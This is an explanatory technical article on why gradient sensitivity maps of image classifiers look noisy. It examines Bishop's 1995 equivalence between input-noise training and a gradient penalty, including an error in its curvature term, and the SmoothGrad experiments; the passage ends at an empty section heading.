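# Training neural networks with input noise to make their sensitivity maps clearer

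## What a sensitivity map shows and why it looks noisy

A sensitivity map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, shows how strongly each part of an input affects a neural network's output. For a network that classifies photographs, the map has the same shape as the photograph, and a bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would change the output a lot. Researchers use these maps to find out what a classifier relies on, for instance whether the label "gazelle" comes from the animal or from the grass behind it.

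Raw sensitivity maps tend to look like television static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) reported in *SmoothGrad* that the maps look cleaner when the network has been trained on images with random noise added. Engineers had long added noise during training to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely, so the cleaner maps were a side benefit. It is less clear whether a cleaner map is more accurate, which depends partly on why raw maps are noisy.

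### From pixels to a picture

An image classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a non-linear rule, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the picture by keeping only the largest number in each small window. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

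The partial derivative of a class's logit with respect to one pixel value is the rate at which the logit changes as that value changes. If the derivative is 3, raising the pixel value by 0.001 raises the logit by about 0.003. A negative derivative means that a small increase in the pixel value lowers the logit. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives for all 150,528 pixel values. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network.

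Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained why anyone should read these numbers as importance. Suppose the score were linear, S(x) = w·x + b. Then the size of each weight in w would tell how much its pixel matters, and the derivative of S with respect to a pixel is exactly that weight. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image x₀ a linear approximation holds:

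S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + g·(x − x₀)

where g is the input gradient at x₀. So the map displays the weights of a linear model that imitates the network in the immediate neighbourhood of one image. Much of the trouble with sensitivity maps comes from how small that neighbourhood can be.

To turn g into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues set each pixel's brightness to the largest absolute value among its three colour derivatives. They used logits rather than probabilities, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. The maps contained information about where objects were. Combined with a method that separates objects from background by colour, they located objects in a 2013 competition with 46.4% error, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, although the network had not been trained on object positions.

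### Choices in drawing the map

Two people can draw quite different pictures from the same gradient, depending on how they choose to display it. Smilkov and colleagues went through the main choices, each of which affects how noisy the picture looks.

One choice in drawing a sensitivity map is whether to keep the sign of each derivative. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class and the sign is worth showing. In ordinary photographs the sign depends on the surroundings, so a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by using absolute values for ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of this research.

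A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and if the brightness scale is set by the largest one, the map may look almost entirely black. Capping all values at the 99th percentile solves this, but it also brightens everything below the cap, including the speckle.

Some methods also multiply each derivative by the pixel value. A reasonable argument for this is that in a linear model, the product of weight and input is a feature's contribution to the score. The product also looks sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the input can create an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Multiplying also hides any pixel with value zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on white will not show the ball. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor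 for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) found that a method that multiplies by the pixel's distance from black produced maps that mostly missed dark objects.

A comparison of two networks' maps therefore means little unless the same recipe produced both.

### Where the speckle comes from

The speckle may accurately reflect how the network classifies the image, since the network may rely on scattered pixels in a way that no person would. *SmoothGrad* raises this possibility without ruling it out, and other research gives it some support. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be overturned by tiny changes to the image, and that classifiers learn to use these patterns.

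Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to refute the idea by experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values, which carried no information about the class. A network trained on these images reached about the usual accuracy, yet its maps were not blank over the patch. Kim and colleagues concluded that sensitivity maps can be untruthful. That seems slightly too strong, because the derivative over the patch is not zero, so the logit does change when those pixels change. The experiment showed that a trained network can remain sensitive to pixels that are useless to it, so a bright pixel in the map is not necessarily useful evidence about the class. Their explanation is that ReLU networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the way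 to the output. In 100 images, blanking the internal features that belonged to the object lowered the score much more than blanking those of the background, though by visual inspection the network passed on both kinds about equally.

Smilkov and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that the derivative fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each small region of input space and jumps at the border to the next. Ordinary training doesn't require neighbouring regions to have similar slopes. To illustrate, they took one image x and one random perturbation ε, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01 on the scale of the network's inputs. They plotted the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel along the straight line from x to x + ε, each as a fraction of the largest entry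 in the gradient at that point. A person cannot tell the two end images apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. The three derivatives still changed a great deal relative to the largest entry, so the changes were not just fluctuations in a negligible value.

This example covers one pixel on one path, so it shows that the fluctuation happens but not how common it is. Theory suggests it could be common. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied toy networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise. They proved that the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L with the number of layers L, which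 puts it below one in a thousand at ten layers. In networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. However, these results are for networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken during training.

Saturation causes a different problem, which is that important features look dark in the map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Something similar happens in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested Inception, a well-known image classifier, on 30 photographs at varying brightness. Above 60%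 of full brightness, the activations in the deepest layer measured pointed in almost the same direction as for the full image (a cosine distance under 0.01). When the features that matter have small derivatives, the derivatives of other features set the scale of the map, and the rescaling described above makes them bright. Saturation can therefore make speckle more visible, although it does not create speckle by itself.

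Some of the noise comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it has learned. During the backward pass, a max-pooling layer sends the entire gradient to the one position that held the largest value and zero to its neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the fine-grained content of the gradient layer by layer in ResNet50, a standard image network, and found that it jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. When they removed the finest detail from the gradient, it still predicted the effect of small changes to the image about as well as before. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes grid-like artefacts in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches before processing it. These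 artefacts come from the patches and from the way the network mixes them.

These explanations are compatible, and several of them probably contribute to the noise in a given map. Kim and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers were basing methods on explanations nobody had rigorously verified. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still call it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

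### How a smoother function gives a sharper picture

If fluctuations in the gradient cause much of the noise, a smoother function should help. "Smooth" here means that the gradient changes little between slightly different inputs. This is different from blurring, which averages neighbouring pixels within one map.

A made-up network with two neighbouring pixels, a and b, shows the difference. Let its output be

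f(a, b) = a + 0.01 sin(1000a) + 0.01 sin(1000b)

This function is nearly equal to a, and changing pixel b can never move the output by more than 0.02. But the derivative with respect to a is 1 + 10 cos(1000a), which swings between −9 and 11, and the derivative with respect to b is 10 cos(1000b), which swings between −10 and 10. A map drawn at one input is therefore close to random, and b will often be the brighter pixel. Without the ripples, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b at every input, so the map has a crisp edge between the two. Blurring the original map would mix two nearly random numbers and destroy any edge between them.

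Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, a network whose output changes abruptly as pixel values change will also have a sensitivity map that changes abruptly across the image. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the ReLU was. On a small subset of ImageNet, the average fineness of grain in the raw gradient, with no filtering or averaging of the maps, fell from 0.390 with the ordinary ReLU to 0.202 with a rounded one (in units of one ten-thousandth on their frequency scale). The proof relies on approximations that may not hold for every real network, but the experiment suggests that changing the network's function alone can make the map less noisy.

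Noise can be added during training or afterwards, and the timing affects what the map describes. Evaluation noise is added after training and leaves the network unchanged. The SmoothGrad method uses it by adding noise to copies of the image and averaging their maps. In the two-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the ripples in the averaged gradient by a factor of e⁵⁰. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of another function, the network's output averaged over noisy inputs. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a result that is not the gradient of any such smoothed function. Evaluation noise can also move the gradient to the wrong place. According to *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), this can happen when a noise spike in the background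 becomes the largest value in a max-pooling window, so the gradient shifts to the spike.

When noise is added during training, the network receives freshly perturbed inputs throughout learning and ends up with different weights. Its sensitivity map can then be the raw gradient of the network that makes the predictions, without any averaging. However, this network may be a different classifier from the one ordinary training would have produced, and it may rely on different features of the input.

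### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a person recognises meaningful structure in a map, and faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, strictly defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A person cannot tell whether a map meets that standard just by looking at it. Bacha and George cite work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in which some methods produced similar maps, which may have been legible, even after the experimenters had randomised the network's weights.

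*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) rightly lists sparsity (few highlighted pixels) and stability (similar maps for similar inputs) separately from faithfulness. A method that drew the same small circle on every image would score perfectly on sparsity and stability without being faithful.

Faithfulness is hard to define. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure it by the gap between a map and the network's raw gradient. By that measure, the raw gradient is perfectly faithful, and SmoothGrad's maps are cleaner but less faithful. Yet in the saturation example, the raw gradient is zero for the only input. It correctly describes the effect of a tiny change but misses the effect of removing the feature altogether. Even with a good definition, it is hard to tell whether a strange map reflects a problem with the map or with the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned.

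This is why it matters whether the cleaning happens before or after training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that as long as a network relies on fragile patterns that people cannot see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. If that is right, averaging away the speckle after training hides part of what the network relies on, and a map can be both clear and faithful only if the network no longer uses those patterns.

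## Bishop's 1995 calculation: training noise as a penalty on gradients

The usual explanation of how training noise could remove fragile patterns from a classifier is older than sensitivity maps for image classifiers. Training minimises an error, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, calculated that adding a little noise to the inputs amounts to adding a penalty to that error, proportional to the squared length of the input gradient. ("Tikhonov regularization" is the general name for penalties built from squared derivatives.)

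A sensitivity map is a picture of the input gradient, so the penalty on gradients helps explain why training with noise makes the map clearer, but it doesn't fully explain it. Shrinking every derivative by the same factor would leave the picture unchanged, because drawing the map involves rescaling its brightness. The effect on the map depends on which parts of the gradient shrink most. One step of the calculation is also wrong, and the mistake affects how closely the penalty approximates the effect of the noise.

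### Noise before 1995

People added noise to training inputs before they had a theory of it. Sietsma and Dow had shown by 1991 that it could improve a network's performance on new data, and Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, cite eight early studies with similar findings. In their own demonstration, Reed and Marks trained a network with 671 weights on only 31 points in a plane. When trained for too long without noise, the network learned a needlessly complicated boundary between the two classes. When trained with noisy inputs for the same time and from the same starting weights, it learned a much smoother one.

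In 1992, Reed, Marks and Oh, in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, described the effect as a change in the target. During training, the network receives a noisy input but has to give the clean input's target. Many clean inputs could have produced the same noisy input, but the network can give only one answer, and under squared error the best answer is the average of their targets. If the inputs are evenly spread, this average is the convolution of the target function with the noise density. The convolution replaces each value of the function with a weighted average of the values around it, so a sudden step in the target becomes a gentle slope.

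Reed and colleagues also found that no averaging is necessary for a network with a linear output and one hidden layer whose units follow the S-shaped cumulative Gaussian curve. Its average output over noisy inputs is exactly the output of the same network with each hidden unit's weight vector w and threshold divided by √(1 + σ²|w|²). This hardly changes small weight vectors but shrinks large ones to a length of at most 1/σ, which limits how abruptly any unit can switch on. They checked this on a network with three hidden units, where averaging over noisy samples took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time and rescaling the weights took a few seconds.

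With a finite set of training examples, the best answer is a weighted average of the training targets, with nearby examples weighted more heavily. Statisticians call this kernel regression. Koistinen and Holmstrom explored its connection to training with noise in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*.

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, used a penalty instead of noise to keep small changes in the input from changing the output. They added a term to the training error that depends on derivatives with respect to the input, a forerunner of modern gradient penalties. Matsuoka argued in the same year that adding noise to the inputs is equivalent to reducing the network's sensitivity. Webb (1994), in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks*, asked which function performs best when the training data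 are clean but later inputs are noisy, and found that for small noise the training error needs a specific additional term. Bishop starts his own argument from a formula he credits to Webb.

### From noisy inputs to a penalty

For a network with a single output y(x) and a target t, the squared error is (y − t)². (Bishop's paper puts a factor of ½ in front, which halves every term below.) Training with input noise ε, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ², minimises the average of (y(x + ε) − t)².

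If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the noisy input:

y(x + ε) ≈ y + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

Here g is the input gradient at x, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. Subtracting t, squaring, and keeping everything up to second order in ε gives

(y − t)² + 2(y − t) g·ε + (g·ε)² + (y − t) εᵀHε

Next, average over the noise. The term 2(y − t) g·ε vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The entries of ε are independent, so (g·ε)² averages to σ²|g|². In εᵀHε only the diagonal entries of H survive, and their sum is the Laplacian, written ∇²y. So

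average noisy error ≈ (y − t)² + σ²|g|² + σ²(y − t)∇²y

The middle term is the gradient penalty. The last term multiplies the curvature of the function by the network's current error. Expanding y only to first order before squaring omits this term, even though it is of the same order in σ as the gradient penalty. Reed and Marks take this shortcut in their main text and show in their appendix that it requires H to be zero. Matsuoka's paper contained a related mistake. Bishop mentions an inconsistency in its Taylor expansion, and Grandvalet and Canu (1995) corrected both its calculations and its conclusions in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*.

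Bishop kept the curvature term at first but didn't want to train with it. It requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and it can be negative, so the total error may have no lowest value. His main contribution was an argument for dropping the term.

Examples with the same input x may have different targets, whose mean is m(x). Without noise, the function that minimises the squared error is y = m, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it. Weak noise shifts this minimum only by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the targets, the curvature term is σ²(y − m)∇²y. At the minimum, y − m is of order σ², so the term is of order σ⁴, which is negligible next to the gradient penalty. Bishop therefore dropped it and concluded that the error with the gradient penalty has the same minimising function, and hence the same weights, with or without the curvature term.

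### The linear case

For a linear model, y = w·x + b, nothing needs dropping. The function has no curvature and the Taylor expansion is exact, so

average noisy error = (y − t)² + σ²|w|²

at every noise level, large or small. The penalty is exactly σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This is the well-known method of weight decay, or ridge regression, except that it leaves the constant b alone, as Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, points out.

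The sensitivity map of a linear model is w itself, so this case shows how noise changes a map. Bishop's report works out how weight decay acts in different directions. For inputs centred on zero, its result implies that noise multiplies the part of w along each principal direction of the data by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of the data in that direction. If σ is 0.1, the weights keep 99% of their size along a direction with variance 1, but only 1% along a direction with variance 0.0001.

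So noise dims the map and also removes the weights on patterns that hardly vary in the data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so fine speckle varies much less from photograph to photograph than broad patches of light and dark do. A linear classifier trained with noise would therefore lose its weights on speckle first. Its map would be cleaner and would still describe the classifier exactly, because the classifier would have stopped using those patterns, including any that had been useful.

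Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) make a related point about curved data in *Staying on the Manifold*. Real data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space (the data manifold), and in high dimensions Gaussian noise points almost entirely away from it. Ordinary noise therefore penalises the gradient in every direction, including the many in which the data never vary. When they projected the noise onto the surface, the penalty applied only to the part of the gradient that runs along it. They wanted better predictions on known shapes such as spheres and did not look at sensitivity maps. But if speckle consists largely of gradient components that point off the surface, ordinary noise should clean a map better than projected noise.

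### A small term that moves the minimum

Bishop was right about the size of the curvature term but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because a term can be tiny at the minimum and still determine where the minimum is.

An added term can move a function's minimum even when its value there is negligible, because the shift depends on the term's slope. For example, (a − 1)² has its minimum at a = 1. Adding s(a − 1), where s is a small number, moves the minimum to a = 1 − s/2, because the added term has slope s. The term is zero at a = 1 and −s²/2 at the new minimum, which is negligible compared with s, but dropping it would put the minimum back at 1.

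The curvature term works the same way. Its slope, as y varies, is of order σ², the same as the slope of the gradient penalty. For evenly spread inputs, setting the total slope to zero gives

- with both terms: y ≈ m + ½σ²∇²m
- with the gradient penalty alone: y ≈ m + σ²∇²m

When the noise is weak, the first line agrees with the convolution that Reed and colleagues described. The second line moves the learned function twice as far. Halving the penalty would correct this for evenly spread inputs, but not in general. If the inputs have an uneven density p, both lines gain the same extra term, σ²∇m·∇p/p, and halving the penalty would also halve that term in the second line. With the original penalty, the two methods agree at order σ² only where ∇²m is zero, as it is for a linear target.

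The printed paper also makes a smaller mistake in its formula for squared error, where the curvature term has a coefficient of ½ relative to the squared gradient. Direct expansion gives 1. Bishop's formula for classifiers in the same paper has the correct coefficient, and so does his later report. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, since he drops the term anyway, but Jacobsen and colleagues print the same ½ thirty years later. They remove the term by assuming that the network fits every training target exactly, which makes the term's value zero but again doesn't determine its slope.

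An (1996) came close to this objection in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*. He derived the error that noisy training minimises and described the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those in the regularization approaches, which is a better description than "equivalent". In his simulations, input noise improved performance on new data in a regression problem and a classification problem.

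Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) first tested the dropped term directly in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, which studied noise added to a network's weights. The same algebra applies, with derivatives taken with respect to weights instead of inputs. They trained some networks with a penalty that included both terms and others with a penalty that left out the term Bishop dropped. On ImageNet, the penalty without that term raised test accuracy by 1.6%, while the full penalty, like weight noise itself, gave little improvement. Because the experiment concerned weights and accuracy, it supports the objection to Bishop's argument about inputs only by analogy.

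### What happens to a ripple

To see how much the mistake matters, suppose the input x is a single number, spread evenly over a long interval, and the target is a ripple, r·sin(kx), where r is its height and k sets how fast it oscillates.

Averaging a sine wave over Gaussian noise only reduces its height, so exact noise training on the ripple r·sin(kx) learns a ripple of height r·exp(−k²σ²/2). With the gradient penalty, the best function satisfies y − σ²y″ = r·sin(kx) and has height r/(1 + k²σ²). Keeping both terms of the expansion gives a height of r(1 − k²σ²/2). The table lists the fraction of the original height that remains in each case.

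| kσ | Exact noise training | Gradient penalty | Both terms of the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.10 | −3.5 |

When kσ is 0.1, noise removes about 0.5% of the ripple and the penalty removes about 1%, which is the factor of two from above. For fast ripples the order reverses, and noise removes almost 99% while the penalty removes 90%. The last column partly supports Bishop's objection to the curvature term. Keeping the term gives the right answer for weak noise, but at kσ = 3 it turns the ripple upside down and makes it three and a half times as tall.

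Training noise and the gradient penalty both suppress fast ripples much more than slow ones, which is the most important part of Bishop's account for sensitivity maps. The derivative of a ripple has height rk, so the tiny ripples in the previous section's two-pixel function dominated its gradient. With k = 1000, as in that function, and σ = 0.01, the gradient penalty would cut the swings in the derivatives from 10 to about 0.1. Training noise would remove them almost entirely, as evaluation noise did.

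Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) described this more generally in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*. Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They showed that the squared-gradient penalty falls mainly on the high-frequency waves.

In the example, the ripple is part of the target. A network trained with noise gets that target slightly wrong, and its clean map describes the network correctly but no longer shows a dependence that exists in the data. If the ripple instead arises because the network fits its training points with a function that oscillates between them, noise can remove it without this loss. Reed and Marks explain that ordinary training specifies the target only at the training points, whereas noisy training in effect specifies it everywhere.

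### Confident predictions

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. For a network with one output y between 0 and 1, read as the probability of the class, this error is −t ln y − (1 − t) ln(1 − y). Bishop repeated his argument for it and arrived at the penalty

½σ² |∇y|² / (y(1 − y))

The denominator goes to zero as y approaches 0 or 1, so the penalty seems to be heaviest on confident predictions. But this is the gradient of the probability, and sensitivity maps usually show the gradient of the logit. If a is the logit, then y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and ∇y = y(1 − y)∇a. Substituting this gives

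½σ² y(1 − y) |∇a|²

so the weight on the logit's gradient is largest when the classifier is undecided. It is 0.25 at y = 0.5 and 0.0099 at y = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. Bishop notes that derivatives become simpler in terms of the logit, but he does not write out this form.

People mostly draw sensitivity maps for images that the network classifies confidently, and for those images the penalty on the logit's gradient nearly vanishes. This makes it harder to explain clean maps with Bishop's penalty. The penalty could still affect these maps indirectly, because the same weights process all images, and the penalty acts on all images early in training and on those the network is unsure about later.

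The exact effect of the noise need not vanish either. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, so that its logit is about 4.6, and the logit is linear in the input and so steep that the noise typically moves it by 5. Bishop's formula puts the average error at about 0.13. The true average is about 0.57, because the noise often pushes the logit below zero and the network then confidently gives the wrong answer. The formula misses this because it uses only the slope and curvature of the error at the clean image, where the error is almost flat. Strong noise can therefore keep penalizing steep logits even when the formula predicts little penalty.

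Camuto and colleagues give the penalty for many classes. If p is the probability of a class, the weight on the squared gradient of its own logit is p(1 − p), and further terms link the gradients of different classes. The penalty therefore depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes no probability and no training error, with or without noise. That function would still appear in the map of any single logit, but training noise does not penalize it.

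### When the expansion fails

A Taylor expansion uses only the derivatives at one point, so it works only if the function's slope and curvature stay roughly the same over the range of the noise. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, avoided the expansion by treating Gaussian noise exactly. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise is mathematically the same as letting heat spread from an initial pattern of temperatures. They showed that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall. This is a problem because people use noise on networks that are not smooth enough.

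Bishop's expansion works particularly badly for ReLU networks. Inside each linear region the second derivatives are zero, so the curvature term is zero too, and at the borders the second derivatives do not exist. For a single ReLU with its corner at zero, noise raises the average output by about 0.4σ when the input is exactly at the corner. No expansion of Bishop's kind can produce this increase, because it is proportional to σ, not σ². If the input is slightly below the corner, the slope and the curvature are both zero, so the expansion wrongly predicts that noise has no effect. Dauphin and colleagues suggest thinking of the second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike at the corner, which contains all the curvature but is missed by a calculation at a typical input. Judging by the fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues plotted, realistic training noise probably moves inputs across many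 such borders.

Camuto and colleagues provide the best evidence that the penalty is still a useful description. They added noise to the input and to every hidden layer, with variances from 0.1 to 4, and compared the gradient penalty with the rest of the noise's contribution to the error. In six-layer networks, the penalty was larger for each of 250 sets of random starting weights and remained larger through the first 100 training steps. They also trained networks on photographs of house numbers with the penalty in place of noise of variance 0.1, and the test error followed a similar course to the one with noise. However, those networks used a smooth relative of the ReLU, and they compared the sizes only at the beginning of training, before a network is likely to have learned a strongly curved function.

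In a recent experiment, Bishop's account failed at larger noise levels. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, adapted an image-generating model to detect damaged areas in scans of tissue slides. During training they fed random numbers into the input that normally carries a description of the image. This increased the separation between damaged and clean areas from 1.34 to between 1.71 and 1.82 standard deviations, and they explained the gain with Bishop's argument. The argument is sound in their setting because the target does not depend on the noisy input, so the average target has no curvature in that direction and dropping the curvature term does no harm. But when they varied the noise level over an eightfold range, the benefit stayed about the same, although the penalty should have grown 64-fold. They acknowledge that the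 strongest noise lies well outside the range where Bishop's result applies.

Training with noise and training with the penalty also differ when the training set is finite. The penalty applies only at the training points, so a sufficiently flexible network can satisfy it by being flat at each point and steep everywhere else. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, compare this to standing on the tip of an infinitely sharp spike, where the gradient is zero although the function falls steeply on all sides. Noise of a fixed size moves the inputs away from the training points, so the steep slopes around those points would increase the training error.

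### Noise, penalty or both

Bishop's 1995 paper offers the gradient penalty as a practical alternative to training with noise, which he did not recommend. It also gives a formula for correcting the weights of an already trained network. The formula uses the penalty without the curvature term, and in the ripple example with weak noise it would overcorrect by a factor of two.

In *Regularization and Complexity Control*, Bishop argues that explicit penalties should be the method of choice for most applications. A penalty can incorporate prior knowledge, such as the fact that a shifted or rotated letter is still the same letter, and it can have several separately adjustable strengths. His other reason was that training with noise takes more computation. The training algorithms he had in mind process the whole data set at every step, so noise requires many copies of the data, and his own comparison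 on measurements from oil pipelines used ten copies of every point. This reason is much weaker now, because networks train on small batches and drawing fresh noise for each batch adds almost no computation. Moutselos and Maglogiannis describe the added computation as negligible. A gradient penalty, by contrast, requires differentiating through the gradient calculation itself.

Rifai and colleagues proposed combining input noise with an explicit gradient penalty, evaluated at noisy copies of the input. They worried that the curvature term, which can have either sign, might reward very strong curvature if the network's predictions were too high or too low on average. Penalising the gradient throughout a small neighbourhood also penalises changes in the gradient, and therefore curvature. Noise alone penalises squared curvature only at order σ⁴, but the combined method does so at order λσ², where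 λ is the strength of the gradient penalty, so one can adjust the curvature penalty separately.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits, using networks with S-shaped hidden units. The best results came with noise with σ = 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage of test digits each network misclassified on MNIST, a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels, and USPS, a smaller set of digits.

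| Training method | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.82 | 2.01 | 5.74 |
| Weight decay | 1.66 | 2.20 | 5.6 |
| Noise | 1.33 | 1.7 | 4.85 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.31 | 1.65 | 4.85 |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 1.19 | 1.51 | 4.6 |

Noise and the gradient penalty did almost equally well. On MNIST, the number of misclassified digits differed by two out of 10,000 test digits. At least for accuracy, this fits Bishop's view that the two do much the same thing. Using both reduced the errors a little further on all three sets, which suggests that they are not identical, though it might only mean that each was slightly too weak on its own. Rifai and colleagues also tried ReLU units and were surprised that these seemed to gain less from noise than from the gradient penalty alone.

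## The 2017 SmoothGrad experiments with noise in training and evaluation

Smilkov and colleagues studied how noise affects sensitivity maps, while Rifai and colleagues, like most people who studied noise in those years, focused on accuracy. The paper by Smilkov and colleagues is mainly about noise in evaluation. It reports as a side result, in one short section and two figures, that training noise makes the maps cleaner, and it is still the usual source for that claim.

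### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad starts from one image and a trained network. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, computes the input gradient at every copy, and averages the results. If S is the network's score for a class, then

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) [∇S(x + ε₁) + ∇S(x + ε₂) + … + ∇S(x + εₙ)]

where the entries of each ε are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The weights never change, and the only cost is n backward passes instead of one. Nothing in the recipe depends on the raw gradient in particular, so people also use it to average the maps of other methods.

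With many copies, the average approaches the gradient of the smoothed function from the first section, the network's average output over noisy inputs. Call it S_σ; it is the convolution of S with a Gaussian. Moving x slightly moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

∇S_σ(x) = average of ∇S(x + ε)

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state this as a proposition and derive a limit on how fast the map can change. If the score never exceeds F in absolute value, the SmoothGrad maps of two inputs differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the inputs. Doubling the noise level σ cuts this limit to a quarter. The raw gradient of a ReLU network has no such limit, because it jumps at the borders between linear regions.

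SmoothGrad's average can also be understood through LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad gives the same result, on average, as a version of LIME that alters its copies with Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad therefore displays the weights of the linear model that best fits the network over all the noisy copies, whereas the raw map displays the weights of a linear model that holds only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. If the network is far from linear over the noisy copies, even the best linear fit may be poor.

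*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, and instead expands the average into the plain sensitivity map plus a series of higher-order derivatives of the score. The expansion is correct for a function with enough derivatives, but it doesn't contradict the convolution. For S = sin(kx), the series multiplies the plain derivative by 1 − k²σ²/2 + k⁴σ⁴/8 − …, which adds up to exp(−k²σ²/2). Convolution shrinks the ripple by the same factor, and it smooths the gradient because this factor is smaller for faster ripples. For ReLU networks the series fails for the same reason as Bishop's expansion, but the convolution remains valid.

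### Noise level and number of samples

Smilkov and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and a small convolutional network for the MNIST digits, based on a TensorFlow tutorial. They considered the numerical evaluation of sensitivity maps an unsolved problem and judged all their results by eye.

In the SmoothGrad experiments, the noise level was the standard deviation of the noise, σ, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest input values. For Inception, levels of 10 to 20% seemed to give the best balance between reducing noise in the map and keeping the structure of the image, although the ideal level varied from image to image. The maps changed little beyond 50 samples. One would expect this from averaging, since the random variation in an average of n independent maps is 1/√n of that in a single map, or 14% with 50 samples and 7% with 200.

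On pixel values from 0 to 255, a noise level of 10 to 20% means a standard deviation of about 25 to 50, which is visible as heavy grain. Smilkov and colleagues used a perturbation too small to see in their path plot showing how fast gradients fluctuate. The noise that gives good maps is therefore much larger than needed to average out fluctuations on that scale, which matters for explaining why the method works.

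### Training noise and evaluation noise together

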